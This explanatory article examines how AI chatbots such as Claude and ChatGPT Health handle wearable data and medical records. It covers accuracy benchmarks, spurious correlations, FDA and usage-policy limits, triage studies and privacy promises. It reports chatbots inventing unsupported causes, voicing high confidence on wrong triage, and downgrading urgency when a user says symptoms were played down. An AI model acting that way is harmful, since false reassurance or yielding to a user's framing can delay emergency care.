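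The other account in that article is much more favorable. Amy Gleason, an adviser at the federal agency that runs Medicare, described how her 27-year-old daughter, Morgan, used ChatGPT Health. Morgan has juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames the muscles and skin. A cell therapy trial had rejected her because she also had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. She uploaded her records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find another trial.

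ChatGPT suggested the same trial and told her that she appeared to have a different, slower form of colitis, which wouldn't exclude her. It also found an old report on her tonsils that recommended checking for autoimmune disease, which Gleason said no one had noticed during the 15 months it took to get a diagnosis. MedCity News doesn't report whether her doctors agreed about the colitis or whether the trial accepted her.

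Fowler and Gleason could both be right, because they describe different tasks. ChatGPT found statements in Morgan's written records, which a doctor can look up and judge. For Fowler, it had to turn millions of imprecise readings into an assessment, which he could check only against his doctor's opinion. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UC San Francisco and spoke alongside Gleason, called such tools useful but expected the best ones for patients to be more tailored to each person than a generic chatbot.

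Fowler's test covers one man's data and two products in their first weeks, when ChatGPT Health still had a waitlist. His column doesn't name the Claude model he used, but it was no newer than Opus 4.5. The test shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen now.

### How well models read a long record

A much larger test, *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 14 models up to 500 days of measurements from each of 200 people. The 16 daily measures included steps, resting heart rate, sleep duration, VO2 max and stress. The models also got each person's age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index, and results for up to 17 blood markers where they mattered.

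The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote 4,084 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, so random guessing would score about 10%. About 2,700 were data questions, which require calculation, such as finding a trend or working out how long a measure took to recover. The other 1,400 or so were health questions, which require interpretation, such as assessing a risk or choosing a recommendation. A program computed the correct answers from each person's measurements.

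| Model | All questions | Data | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.2% | 47.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 25.3% | 53.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came second but got two in five questions wrong. It was nearly level with Gemini on health questions but 18 points behind on data questions. Its main weakness was therefore in working out what the measurements showed, rather than in interpreting them.

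Scores varied widely by type of question. Gemini was right 94.4% of the time when counting a measure's excursions, but only 35.9% of the time on questions about recovery time. When models had to infer one measure from its relationship with another, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 40.5%.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether models were using the data or guessing from general patterns. Steps and active calories rise together for everyone, so a model can guess that link without the data, but the link between resting heart rate and stress differs from person to person. When the links were equally strong, GPT-5.4 was right for 63% of the predictable pairs and 15% of the pairs that vary by person. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71% and 67%, though the second figure has a margin of error of 16 points. When the researchers removed all the daily measurements, Claude's overall score fell to 17.3%. Both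 results suggest that Claude was using the person's data.

The benchmark could be easier or harder than ordinary use. It supplies ten possible answers, one of which is correct, which a user asking Claude about their sleep wouldn't do. Versions of Opus newer than 4.6 may score higher.

### Why calculation matters

Language models produce text one token at a time, and they can make arithmetic mistakes along the way. To average 500 nights of sleep by reading them, a model has to add 500 numbers without losing its place. An association takes more work. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient:

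r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here, x might be a day's steps and y that night's sleep, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two measures have no straight-line relationship. With 500 days of data, a model has to subtract an average from each of 1,000 numbers, multiply 500 pairs of differences and square every difference before it can add anything up. A short program does this in a fraction of a second without arithmetic mistakes.

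Lee and colleagues measured the difference by letting GPT-5.4 write and run Python code:

| GPT-5.4 | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 51.2% | 71.3% |
| Data questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Health questions | 63.5% | 68.1% |
| Questions about one measure | 59.1% | 63.8% |
| Questions about several measures | 45.7% | 76.5% |

With Python, GPT-5.4 scored close to what Gemini scored without it. Most of the gain came on questions that combined several measures, which need the most calculation. Adding summary statistics, such as minimums and maximums, made little difference, bringing the score to 51.9%. Replacing the numbers with charts lowered it to 36.6% or less, so showing a model charts is a poor substitute for letting it calculate. The researchers tried Python only with GPT-5.4. Claude might also gain, because it too did worse on data questions, but we don't know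 by how much.

Code helps only if it retrieves the right data. *LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about the diet, sleep, activity and mood of 100 people. GPT-4o answered 57% correctly when it read the data, but only 35% when it had to write a database query first. It wrote a correct query for just 36% of the questions, though it then answered 96% of those correctly. The only Claude model tested was Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, which also did worse with queries.

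Tian and colleagues then built a system that breaks a question into steps, retrieves data for each and leaves the arithmetic to fixed tools. They report clear improvements on the hardest questions. This suggests that a model should be able to check a result and try again if it looks wrong, instead of relying on a single query.

It isn't clear whether Claude calculates in this way with connected phone data. Anthropic writes in its release notes that Claude can read and analyze health and fitness data and show the results in native charts. In a help article, Anthropic explains that Claude can run code, including in the mobile app, and that this is on by default for Free, Pro and Max users, but the article describes analysis of uploaded data. Anthropic's developer guide *Code execution tool* explains that Claude runs code when a request would benefit from computation and that people can also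 ask for it.

Anthropic doesn't state in these documents that Claude can run code on readings from Apple Health or Health Connect. It may well be able to, but a chart doesn't prove it, because an app can draw one from the raw readings without calculating a trend or a correlation. Users can ask Claude to calculate the answer with code and show them the code. If Claude can't, they can upload the daily values in a spreadsheet instead.

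### Six patterns from nothing

Accurate calculation doesn't prevent false patterns. It can even produce more of them, because a program can compare everything with everything else.

Suppose a man gives Claude 90 days of the 16 measures in WearableQA and asks which ones are linked. There are 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs. A conventional statistical test has a 5% chance of finding a link between two unrelated measures, so even if no pair is related, about 6 will appear linked by chance, just as a large blood panel produces flags in healthy people. Claude could calculate every result correctly and still present these chance links as personal insights.

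With 90 days of data, a correlation passes the test if it is stronger than about 1.96 / √90, or 0.21, in either direction. A correlation that weak accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a measure.

Looking for delayed effects makes the problem worse. The WearableQA program also compared each pair of measures with delays of up to three days in either direction to find the strongest link. That makes seven comparisons per pair and 840 in total, of which 42 would pass by chance.

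The figure of 6 also assumes that each day is independent of the day before, which is rarely true of bodies or habits. Someone who is stressed on Monday is often still stressed on Tuesday, so 90 days contain less information than 90 separate observations. If *a* and *b* are the correlations of each measure with its own value the day before, the effective number of days is roughly:

90 × (1 − *ab*) / (1 + *ab*)

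If each measure has a correlation of 0.7 from one day to the next, 90 days of data carry only about as much information as 31 independent days. Unrelated measures will then pass the 0.21 correlation limit about 25% of the time, which gives 30 false patterns instead of 6.

Several checks can remove them. The table shows how many of the 120 unrelated pairs each would let through, on average, if the days were independent:

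| Check | False patterns left |
|---|---|
| The 5% test alone | 6 |
| The pair passes again, in the same direction, in the next 90 days | 0.15 |
| A stricter test that divides the 5% among all 120 pairs (correlation above about 0.36) | 0.05 |
| A correlation of at least 0.5 | Almost none |

Repeating the test on new data is the easiest check to understand, and a user can do it by waiting three months. That isn't enough when readings on nearby days are similar, because about four of the 30 false patterns would pass again. Claude should use the effective number of days instead, which raises the 5% limit from 0.21 to about 0.35.

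Strict limits can miss real correlations. If the true correlation between the man's walking and his sleep were 0.3, the test with the 0.36 limit would miss it about three times in four. Claude could mention such a link as something to watch, provided it also said how many pairs it had searched.

Lee and colleagues faced the same problem of making sure the patterns in their data were real. They worked with 28-day periods and required a correlation of at least 0.5, in the same direction in both halves of the period. The correlation also had to hold when any single day was removed, and in at least 80% of 30 random resamples of the days. These checks would catch a strong correlation created by one extreme day, such as a marathon followed by 11 hours of sleep.

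They also matched one person's measurements with a stranger's, where no real link could exist. They discarded any kind of pattern that appeared in more than a fifth as many mismatched pairs as real ones. A user can do something similar by asking Claude to compare each night's sleep with the steps from 30 days earlier. If that produces nearly as many apparent links as the correct dates do, the method is mostly finding noise.

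The researchers filtered out weak and unstable patterns, so the benchmark mainly measures whether a model can find real patterns. It is a much weaker test of how often Claude would report patterns that aren't there.

### From a link to a cause

Even a link that passes every check may not be causal. Perhaps the man sleeps longer on days when he walks more because he does both on his days off. The data may not include which days he worked, so Claude wouldn't know this unless it asked.

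Models often give a cause anyway. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 14,922 explanations that three models wrote for unusual days in the lives of US college students. The data came from phones, wearables and questionnaires. A day counted as unusual if the student's activity, sleep or mood was well below their own recent average. The model saw data from that day and the days just before it.

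The researchers then scored each explanation on 16 yes-or-no questions about whether it went beyond the evidence, such as by naming a cause that the data didn't support or inferring an emotion that no one had recorded. When given an ordinary request for an explanation, the models overreached on about 14% to 17% of the questions, depending on the dataset, or a little over two questions per explanation.

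The models rarely got the order of events wrong. They usually described the unusual day correctly but attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. A day counted as unusual if it was only one standard deviation below average. If a student's days followed a bell curve, about one in six would fall that low, so many of these days may have had no special cause.

More data didn't reliably help. In one dataset, adding information about phone use, conversations, classes and deadlines left the score at about 17%. The model can use a deadline to tell a plausible story about why a student slept badly, but the calendar entry isn't evidence that the deadline kept the student awake. In the other two datasets, extra information did reduce overreach. People who connect both their watch and their medical records to Claude may therefore get better-grounded explanations or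 merely more convincing ones.

Instructions helped more. Zhu and colleagues told the models to stay within the evidence, mention missing data, separate observations from inferences and express uncertainty. This reduced overreach by about 60% in GPT-5-nano, but by only 6% to 18% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama-3.2-3B, it sometimes increased overreach, though from a very low level. Cautious wording didn't always prevent overreach, because "this may reflect stress" still offers stress as an explanation when nothing in the data points to it.

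The study is limited as evidence about Claude, mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 only scored the explanations and the three models tested were all small. Larger models may be more careful. The scores are also somewhat subjective, since two of the researchers checked 100 explanations and agreed only 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach.

The man could run a small experiment to find out whether walking affects his sleep. For six weeks, he could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to take a long walk that day, then compare his sleep after the two kinds of day. Because the coin toss is unrelated to his work schedule, work should affect both groups about equally. Claude could help plan the experiment and calculate the result. The result would cover only one man over six weeks, but it would be much better evidence than a correlation.

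### Systems built for health data

Topol told Fowler that analyzing this kind of data well would take a dedicated model that accounts for noise and connects the measurements to people's later health. Google has built several systems that do some of this.

One was Fitbit Insights explorer, which US Fitbit Premium subscribers with Android phones could try from October 2024 to February 2025. According to Winslow and colleagues, it first identified the dates, measures and calculation that a question required. Ordinary software then computed the figures and compared readings such as resting heart rate with the person's usual range, and a Gemini model then explained the result. A later version could write code for more complex questions. When it lacked the data for an answer, it was designed to explain what was missing, which is what Fowler wanted from ChatGPT and Claude.

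Google released the system in stages to more than 13,000 people who had agreed to take part. Winslow and colleagues report that this exposed problems that hadn't appeared in earlier tests.

Google's researchers have also built two experimental agents, systems in which a model plans several steps and uses tools. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) summarizes both. PHIA, by Merrill and colleagues, reasons in steps, runs code on wearable data and looks up health information. The other, which *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) presents in detail, has one part that analyzes the numbers, one that supplies medical knowledge and draws on health records, and one that coaches the user toward goals. Xu and Heydari (2025), who worked on it, call it a research prototype.

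Other researchers at Google have changed the model itself. Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching*, gave a version of Gemini extra training on sleep and fitness. Liu and McDuff (2026), in *SensorFM*, describe a model trained directly on more than a trillion minutes of sensor data from five million people. They report that what it learned carries over to 35 health prediction tasks and that it could supply evidence to a health agent. This model is the closest of Google's systems to the one Topol described, because it learns from the measurements themselves and researchers can test its predictions against people's health.

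These systems show that a company can separate calculation from explanation and give each to a suitable tool. The evidence that they give people better answers about their own data is weaker. Lee and colleagues point out that the objective test of PHIA used simulated people and mostly involved looking up or combining values. Human raters judged the three-part agent, and its test set had only 50 examples.

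Those criticisms apply to much of the field. In *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) reviewed eight benchmarks, including LifeAgentBench and the ones for both agents. Of the 27,801 test questions they could sort by type, 99.5% asked for data analysis, such as a total, an average or a comparison. Only 0.2% asked about data quality, such as whether readings were missing. None tested whether a model would notice a change in how the data were collected, as when Fowler bought a new watch.

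Some questions made no sense, such as one about how many days the user had slept 519 minutes or less "today". Others were far more precise than most people would ask. Real users often start with a vague question and expect the model to ask what they mean, but the reusable benchmarks scored only a single reply.

WearableQA was not among the eight. It improves on many of them by using real people's data, including the devices' errors, but Lee and colleagues don't describe any questions about a change of device. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar would like future tests to check not only whether a model can answer "how much sleep do I get on average?" but also whether it first makes sure there are enough sleep data, and whether it helps the user collect more if there aren't.

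## Where explaining ends and medical advice begins

Most people who ask whether their cholesterol has risen also want to know what to do about it. Anthropic's position is that Claude can explain the result, but a clinician should decide what to do. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it had designed Claude to add disclaimers that fit the context, acknowledge uncertainty and refer people to health professionals for personal guidance. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the company also said that Claude has no separate health-tuned version and can give only general context for health data, not personalized clinical analysis.

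That last statement is hard to reconcile with the product. People connect their records to get answers about themselves, and Claude can explain cholesterol in general without them.

### Five questions about one record

Suppose a 59-year-old woman has connected HealthEx. Her LDL cholesterol was 118 mg/dL in May 2024 and 162 in November 2026, and the laboratory prints an upper limit of 130. Her last blood pressure was 142/88. The record lists no statin, and her doctor hasn't commented on the new result. She asks Claude:

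1. What is LDL?
2. Is mine high?
3. Has it risen?
4. Should I take a statin?
5. I have chest pain. Can it wait until Monday?

Claude can answer the first three questions from general knowledge and her results. Her LDL is above the limit and has risen by 37%, which is more than chance usually causes. But "Is mine high?" can also mean "Is it too high for me?", and the answer to that depends on her other risks, such as a past heart attack.

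To decide whether she should take a statin, a doctor would usually estimate her ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from her age, blood pressure, cholesterol, and whether she smokes or has diabetes. The doctor would then weigh the benefit against side effects and her own wishes. Claude could find many of those facts in her record and might then write "You should take a statin" or "Guidelines recommend a statin for people at your level of risk." The second sentence is phrased as information, but she would probably read it as the same advice.

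It is therefore more useful to ask whether Claude is choosing a course of action for this person than to look at the wording, which is a poor test. Claude could stay on the explaining side by describing how doctors make the decision, pointing out which facts are missing and suggesting that she ask for a risk estimate. But if her risk is clearly high and she has no regular doctor, a vague answer could leave her untreated for months.

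The chest pain question shows why Claude can't avoid giving medical advice altogether. A cholesterol result from last month can't rule out a heart attack, so Claude should tell her to call 911 if the pain is new or unexplained. Withholding that advice would be worse than giving it. An unnecessary trip to the emergency department would take time and money, but false reassurance could lead her to wait until Monday, which could kill her.

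### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* draws the line at about the fourth question. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. It has special rules for "High-risk AI Recommendations", which in medicine include diagnosing a condition, recommending or changing a treatment, and interpreting someone's symptoms or test results for triage (deciding how urgently they need care).

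Anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation must have a qualified person review it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. They must also tell that individual that AI produced it. Applied to the woman's questions, the policy gives these results:

| Question | Likely status under the policy |
|---|---|
| What is LDL? | Exempt as general information |
| Is mine high? | Unclear |
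| Has it risen? | Unclear |
| Should I take a statin? | High-risk: recommends a treatment |
| Can this chest pain wait? | High-risk: triage |

The second and third questions are unclear because Anthropic exempts general information from its high-risk rules only when it isn't applied to the individual's circumstances. It also exempts help with understanding a diagnosis or advice already given by a qualified person, but her doctor hasn't commented yet. Comparing a number with a printed limit isn't a diagnosis, so the high-risk rules probably don't apply, but no exemption clearly covers it. Many patients now see their results before their doctor comments on them.

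The review rule also probably has no practical effect on someone asking about their own health. The policy covers everyone who uses Claude, including individuals in the app, but a review before delivery requires someone else to see the answer before the person relying on it does. A clinic can have a doctor do this, but the woman reads Claude's answer as soon as it appears.

The policy's history also suggests that the review rule is meant to protect the customers of companies that build on Claude. In an older version, Anthropic listed the rule under requirements for businesses that give consumers legal, medical or financial advice. In a later update, Anthropic explained that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing model outputs, not to dealings between businesses.

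As a result, a startup that sold statin recommendations written by Claude would need a qualified person to review each one, while a Pro subscriber can ask Claude the same question and get an answer that no clinician has checked. The subscriber depends on how Anthropic has trained Claude to respond, including its disclaimers.

### What a disclaimer can do

A caution such as "Your record doesn't show whether you smoke, and that could change the estimate" is more useful than a general disclaimer because the reader can supply the missing fact. If "I'm not a doctor" appears after every answer, it can't help the reader tell a good answer from a bad one.

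Statements of uncertainty have a similar weakness unless a model is less confident when it is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested this by requiring a confidence rating with each triage decision. Of the 1,665 available ratings, 95.6% were high. In all 23 cases where a chatbot rated an emergency as less urgent, it reported high confidence.

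Those ratings came from a fixed format, so Claude may express doubt more usefully in ordinary conversation. But Claude and ChatGPT both graded Fowler's heart despite their disclaimers.

### When software becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws the line differently. Under federal law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some kinds of software from that definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and some that supports clinicians' decisions.

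The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions on January 6, 2026, five days before Anthropic's announcement, and reissued the guidance on clinicians' software on January 29. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software escapes the device definition only if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from medical sensors or test instruments.
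2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a laboratory result.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for the recommendation independently.

A chatbot for patients fails the third condition. The FDA says software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

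One of the FDA's examples comes close to the woman's last two questions. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that uses a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict their risk of future cardiovascular events for a doctor to consider. It would still regulate software that predicted an event in the next 24 hours. This leniency applies only to software for professionals, so it wouldn't cover Claude telling the woman her risk.

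Fitness data fit the wellness exclusion better. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) describes how products that estimate bodily measurements, such as heart rate variability, can stay within the agency's wellness policy. They may show trends and relate them to sleep, activity or stress. They may also suggest that seeing a professional could help, as long as they don't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

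That standard would allow "Your resting heart rate has been above your usual range for two weeks, so it may be worth talking to a clinician" but not "You may have atrial fibrillation." The FDA wrote these conditions for products that take measurements, so they apply only by analogy to a chatbot that reads another company's data.

None of this establishes that Claude is a medical device. The legal test depends heavily on intended use, and Anthropic says it intends Claude to inform people and help them prepare for appointments. The guidance also isn't binding, and the FDA can choose not to enforce device rules on products it considers low-risk.

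In January, FDA Commissioner Martin Makary said the agency's job was to "get out of the way as a regulator" to promote AI innovation, but he ruled out AI making "medical or clinical claims" without FDA review, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If that limit applies to what companies claim about their products, a chatbot could give personal advice without review as long as its maker described it as informational. If it applies to what the chatbot tells people, a statement like "You should take a statin" would require review.

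### How much has the FDA changed?

Makary presented the January documents as deregulation. Ropes &amp; Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that he said the FDA must "adapt with the times" and promised a new framework for AI. According to the National Law Review, he also wrote that the agency was reducing regulation of wellness wearables and of decision-support tools that doctors find useful.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the changes matter. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called them more than minor and thought it unusual that the FDA hadn't sought public comment first. They also noted that neither document specifically mentioned AI, although the January 29 version does list AI among the methods that decision-support software might use. Covington (2026), another law firm, argued that the FDA had kept many of its existing policies and had not fundamentally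 shifted toward deregulation. Covington seems right about patient-facing software, because the exclusion for decision support still covers only tools for professionals.

On August 18, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that writes text or creates images and underlies chatbots. It asked for comments on assessing risk, testing products before sale and monitoring them afterward. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's proposal to judge risk on two scales, one for how independently a device acts and one for how serious a wrong output would be.

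On those scales, Claude's statin and chest pain answers would score the same for independence, since Claude only answers and the woman decides what to do. The chest pain answer would score much higher for seriousness. The Chamber supports the approach but wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, which would leave the status of general chatbots unsettled.

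The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies. Some legal experts question whether the agency has authority over a device that can perform a doctor's duties (Law360 covered the debate in *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). A discussion paper doesn't change any rules, so the January guidance still applies.

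### Good models, poor results with people

These definitions concern what a chatbot tells people, while a randomized trial at Oxford examined what people do with the answers. In the trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave them medical scenarios to imagine happening to them at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache during a night out.

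Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

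The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
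| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The chatbots didn't help. Participants who used their own methods had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and they chose the right level of care about as often. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The table shows that relevant conditions were lost at two points. Some never came up in the conversation, often because participants left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Others came up but were missing from the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly more often.

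The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A connected record could reduce the first loss by listing diagnoses and medications that a person forgets to mention. It can't show a headache that began ten minutes ago, or help someone tell a right suggestion from a wrong one. The researchers found that models' performance on medical exam questions and with simulated patients didn't predict how they would do with real people, so a model with a higher benchmark score won't necessarily have better conversations with them.

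The researchers concluded that current models are not ready for direct patient care, according to Nature Asia (2026). The models they tested are now old, none was Claude, and the participants weren't ill. A sick person may describe symptoms more carefully, or may be too frightened to do so. The trial is strong evidence against assuming that a knowledgeable model will make its users better at judging symptoms, but it can't show how people would do with Claude today.

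### The emergency test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's product soon after its January launch. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

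Half of the cases had a single correct level of urgency:

| Correct level | Cases | ChatGPT Health was right |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

In 52% of its responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, quoted in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, called language models "least safe at the clinical extremes".

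The 52% figure comes from two illnesses, each tested in two versions. One was an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood usually caused by a lack of insulin. In a separate check, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. It seems to have recognized classic emergencies but misjudged patients who were still stable and could quickly get worse.

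Two other results matter more for connected records. Adding test results and vital signs improved overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, but it didn't help in emergencies, where under-triage was 56% with the extra data and 47% without. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. When the message contained only his symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 runs. When it also included normal blood tests, which were irrelevant to how much danger he was in, the banner never appeared. If irrelevant normal results can have this effect, connecting a record could sometimes make an answer less safe.

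### How much depends on the format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test didn't resemble a conversation. The prompt required a letter from A to D and didn't allow the chatbot to ask questions. They reran the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both:

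| Question and answer format | Correct, six models | Correct, Claude Opus 4.6 | Emergencies under-triaged, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 85.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 78.3% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 85.0% | 20.8% |

Someone using Claude would normally write in their own words and get a free-form answer, the format in which Opus did worst. But some of the errors behind the 50% may be disagreements between doctors. Every under-triaged answer in that format advised prompt care, typically the same day, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or symptoms returned. The scoring counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample considered the advice for the two disputed cases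 safe and appropriate.

The objection holds for the headline figure, which changes with the format, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. In an earlier part of the study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original 16 variations of two emergencies described by symptoms alone. Without extended thinking, it recommended emergency care in 7 of 16 asthma runs and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis runs, and was especially inconsistent when someone had played down the symptoms. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. A patient who writes "my husband thinks it's nothing" shouldn't get a less urgent answer for that reason.

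Opus also seldom asked for more information. By a rough keyword count, it asked a question in 17% of its free answers, compared with 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Missing details were a major cause of failure in the Oxford trial, so there is reason to doubt that newer models have solved the problem. A fair test would let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers before scoring its advice, as the researchers recommend.

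Newer models still differ a lot in how often they under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each percentage is based on only 50 responses, and the comparison didn't include Claude.

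### Preparing for an appointment

The best argument for using Claude is that people get little time with a doctor. A primary care visit in the US often lasts about 20 minutes, and a patient may wait weeks for one. Lana McDonald waited two months to discuss her low hemoglobin. Someone who reads a worrying result at 10 p.m. usually has to choose between a chatbot, a web search and no help.

This argument is weaker for new symptoms, because the Oxford trial made that comparison and found no benefit from chatbots. It is stronger for preparing questions for a visit, because a clinician will see the patient before anyone changes a treatment and can provide the qualified review that is missing when Claude answers a subscriber directly.

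For the 59-year-old woman, Claude could put her two LDL results and her blood pressure at the top of a page, followed by questions such as "What is my ten-year risk, and how much would a statin lower it?" and "Could my thyroid or another drug explain the rise?" "Why haven't you prescribed a statin?" would be a worse question, because it assumes the decision is already settled. A doctor can check the figures in seconds, but an error in the summary could waste part of a short visit.

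There is very little direct evidence that such preparation works. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* mentions it as a use but gives no results. Judith Miller suggested a blood test after consulting Claude, and her doctor added it. Her case shows that a prepared patient can influence her care, but not that the care improved, because the test result was normal.

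A trial could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign patients to prepare for a doctor's visit with Claude and their connected record, with a printed list of standard questions, or as they normally would. They could record whether the doctor addressed the patient's main concern, how long the visit took, and how many errors in the drug list were found. The printed list is important because it might provide most of the benefit without patients having to share any records.

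### Do these tools add demand for care?

Better-prepared patients might use appointments well, but they might also book more of them. Christina Farr, who runs the health publication Second Opinion, raised this concern with Anthropic's Syed Mohiuddin at the HLTH conference in Las Vegas on November 16, 2026. Deans reported that she asked what happens when tools that help people identify health concerns lead more people to seek appointments, which are already hard to get.

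Mohiuddin replied that an assistant should put the next step in context by helping a person work out whether they need to be seen in person, which clinician to see, and what their insurance would cover. This would require providers and insurers to share their data and keep it current. He did not say whether the total number of appointments would rise or fall.

In one triage study, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 65% of responses about problems that people could monitor at home, usually by suggesting a scheduled visit. The figure was 95% when it had only symptoms and history, but fell to 34% when it was given test results and vital signs. Such data might therefore prevent many unnecessary visits.

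But a connected record usually won't contain the data that made the difference. For a sore throat, that was a negative strep test from the current illness, which last year's blood work can't replace.

The effect on demand also depends on what people would have done without a chatbot. The Oxford trial is more informative here because it had a control group. Participants who used GPT-4o or Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but Bean and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. The participants were choosing for imaginary patients, and none had to book or pay for a visit.

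Deans points out that the kind of demand matters too. Reminding someone to follow up on a result a clinician has already flagged is different from sending them to a specialist because of a vague symptom. Both add an appointment, so a health system that counts only referrals can't tell whether the tool helped. It would also need to know whether patients reached the right service and how long they waited.

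Mohiuddin's more immediate proposal was to use AI to relieve clinicians of paperwork. That could free up time for the additional patients, but the evidence for it is modest. Deans cites a randomized trial of two AI note-taking tools among 238 physicians, in which one reduced the time spent writing notes by 9.5% and the other made no significant difference. The trial did not measure whether patients got appointments sooner.

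Speaking for himself and not about Anthropic's plans, Mohiuddin added that before AI acts for patients, developers need to test what it does when users push for the answer they want. Claude's inconsistent answers about asthma and ketoacidosis suggest that chatbots that only answer questions need this test too.

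## Who controls the data and what protects them

At launch, Anthropic called the health connections "private by design". It promised that users would have to opt in, could choose what to share, and could disconnect at any time, and that it would not train models on their health data.

| Promise | What it covers | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Starting each connection | The phone's permission screen or the other company's sign-in page, and consent laws in some states |
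| Choice | The types of data Claude can request | The phone or HealthEx's server, which can refuse a request |
| Disconnection | Future requests | Deletion of the digital pass that gives Claude access |
| No training | Users' "health data", which the announcement didn't define | Anthropic's internal controls, and consumer protection law if the promise is false |

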